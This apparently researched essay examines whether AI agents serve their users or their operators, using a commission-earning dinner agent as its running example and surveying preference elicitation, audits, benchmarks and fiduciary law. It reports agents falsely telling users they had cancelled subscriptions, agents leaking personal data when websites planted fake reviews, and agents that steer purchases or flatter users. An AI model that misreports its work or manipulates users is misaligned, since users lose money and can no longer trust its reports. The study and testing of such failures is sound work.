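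The dinner agent only collects a preference when it asks "Burger or bowl?", but it might help the user form one by asking "What were you hoping would change when you said you wanted to eat better?" She may realise that she wanted more energy in the evenings, and that a lighter lunch would help more than a different dinner.

Koralus's argument is philosophical, and other work in this area gives reasons for caution. In Li's study, a sponsored assistant steered simulated shoppers just by choosing which features to ask about. Interviewing people about their ideal feed also seemed to make them harder to please.

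Training an agent to ask good questions is also difficult. If the operator rewards questions that lead to grain bowls, the questions become nudges. If it rewards questions that users enjoy, the agent may learn to flatter them. A better measure might be whether, a month later, the user still accepts her reasons for choosing a dinner, whichever one she chose. But this would require another delayed survey, which few people would answer.

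### Beyond a ranking of options

All these proposals still assume that the user could express what she wants by ranking or scoring options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know roughly how they would trade quality against cost. It argues that this doesn't work for a general assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over many years, because her preferences will change, depend on the setting and sometimes be incomplete.

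A range of weights can represent incomplete preferences. For example, a user might score dinners from 0 to 10 on health and on pleasure, and be comfortable giving health anywhere from 30% to 70% of the weight.

| Dinner | Health | Pleasure | Total if health counts 30% | Total if health counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain bowl | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Burger | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Noodles | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

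The bowl ranks above the burger at some weights in this range and below it at others, so neither is better for her overall. Both rank above the noodles at every weight. An agent that keeps the range can offer her both and drop the noodles, whereas having to give each dinner a single score would make it favour one of the two without good reason.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it gives her the information she needs and doesn't pretend one option is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them develop without manipulating her, and it takes other people's interests into account.

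They point out that developers already do something like this. The people who rate answers in training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they would want for themselves. Their ratings are evidence about the standard that developers are really aiming for. This also separates what this user likes from how an assistant should act on that knowledge, and an agent has to learn both.

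The proposal rules out many behaviours, such as hiding a commission. It is less useful for ordering the shortlist, because two good assistants could reasonably put different dinners first. Somebody also has to write the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate it, and they don't claim to have a definitive version.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) makes a related proposal about how to record what people value. A preference ordering records only which options a person ranks above others, so it treats an addiction, a passing fad and a lifelong commitment alike. Companies also write values as plain text, but the model has to guess what a phrase like "support the user's health" means in a new situation.

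Their alternative is a "thick" model of value, which represents why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy", not living as long as possible. If the dinner agent recorded that its user wants to eat better so that she has energy to play with her children, it could apply that reason to cases she never mentioned. It might suggest an earlier dinner, which it could not derive from a ranking of burgers and bowls.

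Edelman and colleagues also want organisations to preserve information about what users value. They argue that a person's wish for connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. A better model inside the agent won't help much if managers judge the agent by revenue.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a value. An agent might classify the user's love of burgers as a craving when it is part of how she enjoys life. They reply that economists who correct preferences for bias make the same kind of judgement less openly. Plain text may also be a stronger alternative than they suggest, since a user can write down her reasons. A useful test would try both approaches in situations the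 user hadn't foreseen and ask her which agent had understood her better.

### What companies ask of their models

The constitution Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude doesn't need to teach programming to a user who only wants working code.

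OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a set of rules about particular behaviours. It forbids the assistant from being sycophantic or steering users to pursue its own agenda, including by leaving things out. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section intended to stop the assistant from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than break the rules to finish it, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code protects a user who wants to stop her agent, but it doesn't determine which dinner the agent should suggest.

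Anthropic's standard is the closest of the three to reflective preference, and it has the same problem of working out what someone would endorse. OpenAI's rules are easier to check but cover fewer situations.

These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but their models may behave differently. OpenAI's Model Spec already forbade sycophancy when the company released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for being sycophantic. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes favoured sponsored flights and rarely disclosed the sponsorship. Anthropic released that model before the new constitution, so the result doesn't show how well the constitution works. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, so there was no behaviour to compare with it.

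### An audit for commission steering

Travel companies usually test a new assistant by measuring conversion, the share of users who book. Conversion doesn't show whether the assistant serves those users well. One assistant could raise bookings by 3% by finding hotels that suit people better, and another could get the same increase by overselling hotels that pay a high commission.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) presents an audit that isolates how the message describing a travel package affects a traveller's decision. The audit shows the same simulated traveller the same package twice, first with a description written by a language model instructed to maximise commission, then with a plain template giving the price, the commission rate and any extras. Since the traveller and the package don't change, any difference in the decision must come from the message.

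Another language model plays the traveller. It reads each message and rates how well the package seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, and how much risk and urgency it perceives. A fixed rule then decides whether the traveller accepts:

value − price + message effect ≥ threshold

The message effect is

budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

and can't exceed 5% of the budget in either direction. For example, take a traveller with a budget of $1,000 who accepts only packages that seem to be worth at least $50 more than they cost. This one is really worth $35 more. The plain message scores 0.8 for trust and zero for everything else, which adds $12. The total is $47, so she declines. The sales message also scores 0.2 for fit, which adds another $6. The total is now $53, and she accepts.

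Liu ran 143 such pairs with each of two models playing the traveller. With Alibaba's Qwen, travellers accepted 56.6% of packages after the sales message and 48.9% after the plain one, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. With Meta's Llama, the difference was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. In a later run with 270 pairs, the difference was 3.0 points, which was significant.

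Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would be misleading, because the audit used only travellers close to the threshold, where a small push can change the decision, and most travellers may be far from it. Liu also chose the weights in the rule rather than deriving them from data on real bookings.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the commission, because any lively description might sell more packages than a bare template, even if the assistant writing it was trying to help. A fairer test would compare the sales message with one the same model wrote when instructed to serve the traveller. The model that wrote the sales messages also failed one of Liu's quality checks, because 56% of its messages were refusals or hedges.

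The audit can't detect steering that happens before the message, such as leaving hotels off the list, because both versions describe the same package. A fuller audit would also vary the commission and check whether the options change.

### Testing agents that deal with other companies

TourMart tests an assistant that works for the seller. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026; a different Liu) tests personal agents that work for a user but have to book through someone else's website. The user gives clear instructions, such as to take the cheapest option that meets her requirements and to ask before sharing certain details. The website tries to influence the agent with sponsored listings, countdowns, extra form fields and fake reviews.

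The benchmark contains 192 situations, each with a neutral version and nine variants that change one thing. To succeed, an agent must make the right booking, share only the details the service needs, ask for consent and approval where the user requires it, and truthfully report what it did. Liu counts unnecessary questions separately, because an agent could otherwise do well by asking about everything.

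Of 17 open-weight models, the best succeeded in 82% of bookings and the worst in 2%. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question, which shows the tasks were possible. More successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions. This was partly because the weakest models kept repeating themselves, but the pattern remained when Liu left those models out.

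| Pressure from the website | What Liu measured | Neutral version | With the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra "recommended" form fields | Agent shares a detail the service doesn't need | 2.4% | 58% |
| Fake review asking for personal details | At least one of those details reaches the seller | 0.7% | 41% |
| Sponsored "best match" label | Agent books the dearer option it promotes | 11% | 12% |
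| Countdown and scarcity banner | Agent books the dearer option it promotes | 11% | 14% |
| Extra already selected | Agent buys an extra the user didn't want | 0% | 11% |

The sponsored label in Liu's study had far less effect than sponsorship did in Wu and colleagues' flight tests. One likely reason is that the user in Liu's study gave the agent a clear rule for choosing. A clear rule also nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in Maier and colleagues' experiment. Liu did not vary the rule, so this explanation is a hypothesis. The operator in the flight tests had also asked the agent to favour sponsors.

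When users only asked to cancel a subscription, agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, nearly all of them by three models. No agent accepted special offers when users had ruled them out in advance. Of the 440 attempts that failed when the website made cancelling difficult, 184 ended with the agent telling the user that it had cancelled, so the user would have kept paying without knowing it.

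Giving two of the models a checklist of requirements raised their success by 9 and 5 points. Hiding promotional labels, reviews and optional fields from them raised it by 5 and 4 points. Neither change stopped agents from sharing a detail the service needed without first asking the user, even though her instructions required them to ask. Agents did this in 22% of neutral bookings.

Liu tested no closed models, and ran the open ones with little or no reasoning, so the figures don't show how the leading commercial agents would do. The benchmark also measures whether an agent follows instructions, not whether it is good for the user. If a user asked for a burger every night, an agent would have to order one to score perfectly.

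### How far simulated users can replace people

The simulated user in SovereignPA-Bench always knows what she wants, answers every question correctly and never gets tired. A program that asked before every step therefore succeeded 100% of the time, though it asked about two unnecessary questions per booking. Real people make mistakes and approve prompts without reading them. Someone who answers correctly 95% of the time will get three questions in a row right only about 86% of the time. The benchmark probably makes asking look more reliable than it is.

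The realism of the simulated user matters less for other results. For example, whether an agent sent a Social Security number to a restaurant doesn't depend on it. Simulations are well suited to finding failures like this and to comparing two versions of an agent under identical conditions.

They are much less reliable for predicting how people will react. The two simulated travellers in TourMart read the same messages, but the estimated effect was twice as large for one as for the other. Llama rated even the plain template as a good fit for the traveller (0.60 on average), while Qwen rated it as neutral (0.01). No human travellers took part, so we can't tell which, if either, resembles a person. Both could also understate the effect of persuasion, since Salvi and colleagues' chatbots nearly tripled the share of real readers who chose a sponsored book.

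Simulated users also can't regret a purchase unless the researcher decides in advance what they will regret. To find out whether an agent leaves people better off, an operator would have to randomly assign real users to different versions of it. Some time later, once the users know how the agent steered them, the operator would have to ask whether they would make the same choice again.

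## A duty of loyalty to the user, and its limits

A test might show that the dinner agent favours noodles because of the commission, but it can't show that the operator owes the user anything better. The law treats doctors, lawyers and trustees as fiduciaries, who owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve. Several writers want to treat the companies behind AI agents similarly.

### Doctors, lawyers and trustees

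A patient usually can't tell whether she needs the operation her surgeon recommends. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) imagines a doctor with no fiduciary duty, who could manipulate patients into expensive, useless treatments, and the patients might never find out.

A trustee who invests a child's inheritance is in a similar position. The trustee has discretion over something that matters a great deal to the child, makes decisions the child can't check, and has promised to act for the child. The promise is essential, which is why the law doesn't treat managers as their employees' fiduciaries. Managers also have a lot of discretion over their employees' lives, but they haven't promised to put their employees' interests first.

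Loyalty, in the narrow sense used here, forbids a fiduciary from using the position for personal gain without the other person's consent. A trustee who makes an honest mistake may have been careless but has not been disloyal.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin extended this idea to online companies. Balkin (2015) defines an "information fiduciary" as one who takes on special duties about information obtained through a relationship. Facebook and Google learn their users' secrets, much as lawyers learn their clients'. Balkin's 2020 restatement, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, adds that companies use this information to predict and control what people do, and to sell others access to those people. According to Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, the Data Care Act, a US bill, would have made the idea law.

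The comparison with lawyers is a little strained for a social network, which doesn't offer to look after anyone's affairs. It suits a personal agent better, because it holds the user's card details and makes choices in her name. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog (2023) made a related point to the US Senate, arguing that the more exposed people are to language models, the more loyalty, care and confidentiality lawmakers should demand from the companies that deploy them.

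### Why the operator owes the duty

The argument in Lange (2026), *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, has five steps:

1. The operator keeps deciding how the agent behaves. It controls the agent's training, personality and memory, and it can change any of them later. These choices affect the user's time, attention, mental health and ability to make decisions.
2. The user can't protect herself against bad choices. She can adjust her settings or leave, but she can't see the training data or verify that the agent is working in her interest.
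3. She comes to rely on the operator as she tells the agent more about herself and tailors it to her life.
4. By designing an agent that presents itself as acting for her, the operator has undertaken to do so. Fiduciary law can treat such an undertaking as binding even if the terms of service deny it.
5. A party that has undertaken to act for someone, and on whom she reasonably relies, owes her fiduciary duties.

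The duty falls on the company operating the agent because, even if the agent behaves well now, the company could later release an update that favours noodles. Lange uses "developer" for whoever has control. If one company trains the language model and another runs the dinner service, each owes duties for the parts it controls.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because a friendly manner may only be marketing and most people know that companies want to make money. Lange judges the strength of an undertaking by three things: what the agent is for, how much it invites the user to disclose and personalise, and how long the operator expects her to use it. A general-purpose assistant that someone has configured and used for months would qualify. The dinner agent would probably qualify too, since it remembers what the user said in January and orders for her after she puts the phone down.

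A chatbot that someone uses once to book a flight has a much weaker claim. So Lange's argument may not cover the booking assistants that recommended overpriced sponsored flights in Wu and colleagues' tests, although they caused some of the clearest harm.

### Four duties

Lange takes four duties from fiduciary law. The dinner examples show what they might require.

| Duty | What the operator must do | In the dinner example |
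|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not put its own interests, or a third party's, above the user's | Keep the commission from influencing the order |
| Care | Use competent judgement, and find out what it needs to know | Check whether users' diets get worse over months of following its suggestions |
| Candour | Tell her what she needs to know, at the start and when it changes | Disclose the commission, and give notice before changing how the agent ranks restaurants |
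| Good faith | Use its power only for purposes that fit the relationship | Not turn the agent into a diet coach that she never asked for |

The duty of care includes investigating. A user who reads one conversation at a time may miss a slow change that is obvious in data from thousands of people. If the operator could detect the change and doesn't look, it breaches this duty even if its decisions turn out well. But Lange acknowledges that monitoring users more closely also gives the operator more power over them. An operator may limit monitoring to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm.

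Candour matters most when people have come to depend on an agent. Lange cites a study of an AI companion app whose maker changed the companion's behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the app's user community then rose roughly fivefold. Lange thinks a warning at sign-up isn't enough for a lasting tendency such as sycophancy, because users forget it or assume the answer in front of them is an exception.

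The duty of good faith covers a case that the other duties miss. Suppose an operator decides that people would be better off if its assistant challenged them more. It expects to lose engagement, and it announces and explains the change in advance. The operator isn't serving itself or hiding anything, and there is no pattern of harm. Lange still sees a breach, because users signed up for help, not for the operator's view of how they should live. The operator could avoid the breach by making the new behaviour optional. It could also impose a change without breaching the duty if the change were needed to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect other people.

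This is a useful defence against paternalism, but it has gaps. Good faith applies only after someone has signed up, so an operator could launch a bossy diet agent without breaching it. It can also conflict with the duty of care. If monitoring shows that many users are eating badly, the operator has to decide whether they are being harmed or just eating what they prefer. Lange would let independent reviewers examine that decision, but they would face the same question.

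### What to do about the commission

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example similar to the noodle bar's commission. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and buys from the second because its company has a deal with that seller. The purchase satisfies her instruction, so checking it against the instruction would reveal nothing wrong. A human representative who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty.

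The dinner agent could be disloyal even on an evening when noodles are the best choice. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict of interest makes her judgement unreliable. This strict rule is also practical, because the user would find it very hard to prove that she would have enjoyed a grain bowl more, but the operator's accounts show who paid it.

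A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible. If that isn't possible, the fiduciary must neutralise it, so that it doesn't affect the decision. If that fails too, the conflicted activity has to stop. The dinner operator could do any of these:

- It could eliminate the conflict between restaurants by refusing commissions, or by charging them all the same fixed fee per order.
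- It could neutralise the conflict by keeping information about commissions away from the agent and from the people who train it, and by letting outsiders check the results.
- It could stop recommending restaurants, and only place orders that the user has chosen herself.

If every restaurant paid a 10% commission, the operator would earn $1.60 from a $16 burger and $1.20 from a $12 grain bowl, so it would still gain by selling the more expensive meal. A fixed fee per order would remove that incentive, but the operator would still earn nothing when the user cooked at home. Hiding commissions from the agent also won't help much if managers still choose between versions of the agent based on revenue.

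Lange thinks engagement is harder to neutralise than a commission. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas engagement is often what the company trains the assistant to increase. But Lange doesn't condemn every measure of use or approval, since loyalty requires training on signals that track users' benefit. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the operator knows that the ratings reward flattery and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement.

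Some scholars would let the user agree to the commission. On the contractarian view, which Lange attributes to Easterbrook and Fischel, fiduciary duties are the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that steering earns the operator $2 a month from each user and costs the user $5 in worse dinners. Both would be better off if she paid the operator $3 a month for an agent that didn't steer her, so the law should assume a ban on steering. If steering instead earned the operator $5 and cost her $2, both could gain from allowing it in return for a lower subscription.

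Lange leaves open whether this view is right, but holds that the duties go beyond the terms the parties actually agreed. The disagreement matters less while the steering is hidden, because a user can't bargain over a commission she doesn't know about. It matters more if the operator explains the commission clearly and offers a cheaper plan in return. A contractarian could accept that arrangement, but on a stricter view the operator would still have to show that the agent's judgement wasn't compromised.

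### Two other proposals

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, the Stanford HAI brief, propose a narrower duty with more specific rules. It would apply only when an agent has authority to act for a user, and only within the task she has delegated. Companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
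- use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get her consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. They also think existing law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty. An AI agent isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages, and courts usually look for a degree of direct control that a user doesn't have over the operator. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to pass a statute, starting with areas such as healthcare and finance. It probably wouldn't cover the dinner agent at first.

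Erickson bases the duty on how an assistant presents itself. If a company designs a chatbot to seem like an attentive adviser, the company should accept an adviser's responsibilities. The chatbot should disclose a conflict whenever a reasonable person would think its owner's interests compromised it. For example, a chatbot whose owner has taken money from payday lenders would say so when someone asks about small-business loans. If the conflict is serious enough, the chatbot could decline to advise.

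| | Lange | Genasci Smith and colleagues | Erickson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What creates the duty | An implied undertaking and the user's reliance | Authority to act for the user | Human-like design that invites trust |
| Main way to apply it | Changes inside companies | A statute and regulators | Product design, backed by law |
| The noodle commission | Eliminate it, neutralise it or stop | Disclose it, and don't steer against her interests | Disclose it, eliminate it or decline to advise |

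Erickson's test would cover a persuasive chatbot that never buys anything, but the Stanford proposal might not. However, a company could try to escape Erickson's test by making its agent sound like a machine. An agent that silently ordered noodles could do as much harm as one that chatted about them first, so whether it has authority to act seems a better test for the dinner agent.

### What the law requires now

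In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer, not hidden conflicts of interest. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, companies should disclose connections that could materially affect an endorsement's credibility. It is unclear how regulators would apply these guides to an agent that simply buys something.

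When the brief came out in August 2026, no US rule specifically required operators to disclose an agent's conflicts of interest. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, then a discussion draft, would prohibit agent providers from benefiting themselves to the user's detriment. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement focuses on transparency and automated decisions.

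In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act bars designated large platforms from favouring their own products. The AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Tricking someone into buying a disappointing bowl of noodles wouldn't meet that standard, even if the same trick worked on a million people. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, to address problems such as manipulative design and unfair personalisation.

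Any of these laws would be hard to enforce, because users can't see most steering and few would sue over a dinner that cost $6 too much. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore don't want to rely on private lawsuits, and propose that companies report serious incidents to the FTC. That would help with an agent that books a costly partner hotel, but small losses spread over many users could still go unreported unless somebody audited the agent.

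### Can a company serve users and shareholders?

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that this kind of duty can work for large platforms. The directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. If content that keeps people scrolling is bad for them but good for the share price, directors would owe conflicting duties to users and shareholders.

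In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that this misreads company law. Delaware, whose law Khan and Pozen have in mind, requires directors to pursue profit within the company's legal obligations. If a statute forbade the dinner operator to steer users for commission, the operator's directors would have to obey it, as they do food safety laws. Directors who deliberately broke the statute could be personally liable, even if breaking it raised profits. Tuch adds that financial firms already owe duties to clients while trying to make money for shareholders.

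Tuch's argument is more convincing for a clear ban, but Khan and Pozen's worry applies more strongly to a vague duty. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pozen said that shareholders' interests will continue to come first unless reform leaves directors no legal choice. A ban on commissions that vary between restaurants leaves directors little choice, but a duty to act in the user's best interests gives them much more room for interpretation, and they can be expected to read it in the company's favour.

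Khan and Pozen also fear that talk of loyalty will make lawmakers complacent about platforms' power. Even if a dinner agent were perfectly loyal to its users, the company running it could charge restaurants whatever it liked for a listing if it had no competitors. Lange accepts that fiduciary duties should add to regulation and competition policy, not replace them.

### Loyalty doesn't choose the dinner

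A duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the user, but it doesn't determine which of her preferences the agent should serve. An agent would be disloyal to the user in the dinner example if it ordered noodles for the commission. It could loyally order either a grain bowl, in line with her January remark, or her usual burger.

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) asks whether loyalty means obeying people or making decisions in their best interests. An obedient agent would follow whatever the user said last, while an agent acting in her best interests might choose the grain bowl. A discussion reported in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* raised the related question of whether a loyal agent must actively advance its user's interests or only avoid harming her.

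Doctors and lawyers face the same uncertainty, but they have professional standards and often a narrow task. A lawyer in a property dispute knows roughly what winning would mean. A general-purpose agent may deal with someone's meals, savings and friendships in one afternoon, and "best interest" has no settled meaning across them. To decide whether an order served the user's interests, a court would have to answer questions about welfare that philosophers and economists still dispute.

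The duty is easier to apply if it rules out certain reasons for a choice instead of requiring a particular result. Suppose an agent helps a user choose dinner, and the operator earns a commission on some meals. If changing the commission changes the dinner the agent nudges her towards, the agent is serving the operator. An auditor can test for this without deciding what she ought to eat.

This narrower reading also reduces the risk of paternalism. In Erickson's example, a user asks for advice about vapes. A fiduciary assistant could warn him of the risks and still answer, because it should be an adviser and not a moral authority. Erickson would have it refuse to help with self-harm. For cases in between, Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. These questions are sensible, but two loyal companies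 could answer them differently.

### When the agent should refuse its user

An agent can also be too loyal to its user. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the agent, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use the agent. They call an agent misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and they list six ways this can happen.

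| Favoured | At the expense of | Dinner example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | User | It shifts her tastes towards meals that are easier to get right |
| Agent | Society | It spreads false health claims that make its suggestions look good |
| User | Society | It reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four at the last minute |
| Developer | User | It orders noodles for the commission |
| Developer | Society | It sends orders to kitchens that underpay couriers, because they pay it more |
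| Society | User | It refuses to order any meat, to help meet a national emissions target |

Gabriel and Keeling don't regard every imbalance as a moral failure. Strong privacy protections might favour users so much that the developer can't make a profit, but the product could still be aligned.

A duty of loyalty mainly addresses the fourth row. It can't be the only duty because, in the third row, holding five tables serves the user very well. If 100 users' agents did this on a Friday, they would hold 500 tables and their users would need only 100. Meta's Muse did something similar when it repeatedly renewed its reservations on one-of-a-kind luxury goods.

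*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates "direct alignment", whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from "social alignment", which includes its effects on everyone else. Better engineering can help with direct alignment, but social alignment problems usually come from conflicts between individuals and groups, so they need rules that apply to all of them. If only one restaurant-booking agent stopped holding extra tables, its user would lose out and tables would still be scarce. A deposit on every reservation would reduce everyone's incentive to hold extra tables.

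A ban on harming others would forbid too much if any disadvantage counted as harm. For example, an agent that books the last table disadvantages whoever wanted it next. Gabriel and Keeling allow an assistant some partiality towards its user, and suggest that people's rights should settle certain conflicts without any weighing of benefits. Suppose the user asks which evenings her former partner eats at the noodle bar, and the agent could find out from his orders. It should refuse because the information is private, however much she wants it. It may still compete for the last table, as long as it doesn't lie.

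Harder cases depend on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and Keeling want a fair public process to produce the principles for deciding this, and *A Matter of Principle?* argues that developers must be able to justify how an AI system works to the people it affects. That gives couriers and restaurants a say as well as diners. Until such a process exists, the operator decides what counts as disproportionate, and it has an interest in the outcome.

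### When an employer or a parent supplies the agent

In the discussion so far, the agent has worked for the person who uses it. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that agency law normally links one person to one representative, whereas trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. An employer or a parent adds another party. Lange assumes that people choose to use the agent, and leaves open the cases of workplaces and relationships of dependency.

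Suppose an employer provides an agent that books business travel. The company pays, so the agent can reasonably refuse an employee's request for a first-class seat. But if she tells it about a back injury to explain why she needs an aisle seat, sharing that with her manager would exploit information she gave for another purpose. One solution is to divide the duty by task, so that the agent follows the employer's budget rules but uses her medical details only to book a suitable seat.

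This works only if the employee knows about the arrangement. If the agent calls itself "your personal assistant" but reports everything she says, she may confide things she would never tell her employer. And in some conflicts, the agent can't serve both sides. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* notes that a real-estate broker can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. For the same reason, an employer's agent shouldn't offer to negotiate the employee's pay rise for her.

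A parent's position is different, because parents are fiduciaries for their children. A parent can tell the agent that orders a seven-year-old's dinner to leave out fizzy drinks, and the agent can treat that instruction as part of looking after the child. The parent's authority is weaker when the instruction serves the parent, or when the child is old enough to have a reasonable claim to privacy. A sixteen-year-old might ask the agent about an eating disorder and not want her parents to know. Telling them could get her help or stop her from asking again, and the agent can't work out which risk to take from a duty of loyalty to "the user". It can at least tell her, before she confides in it, what her parents will be able to see.
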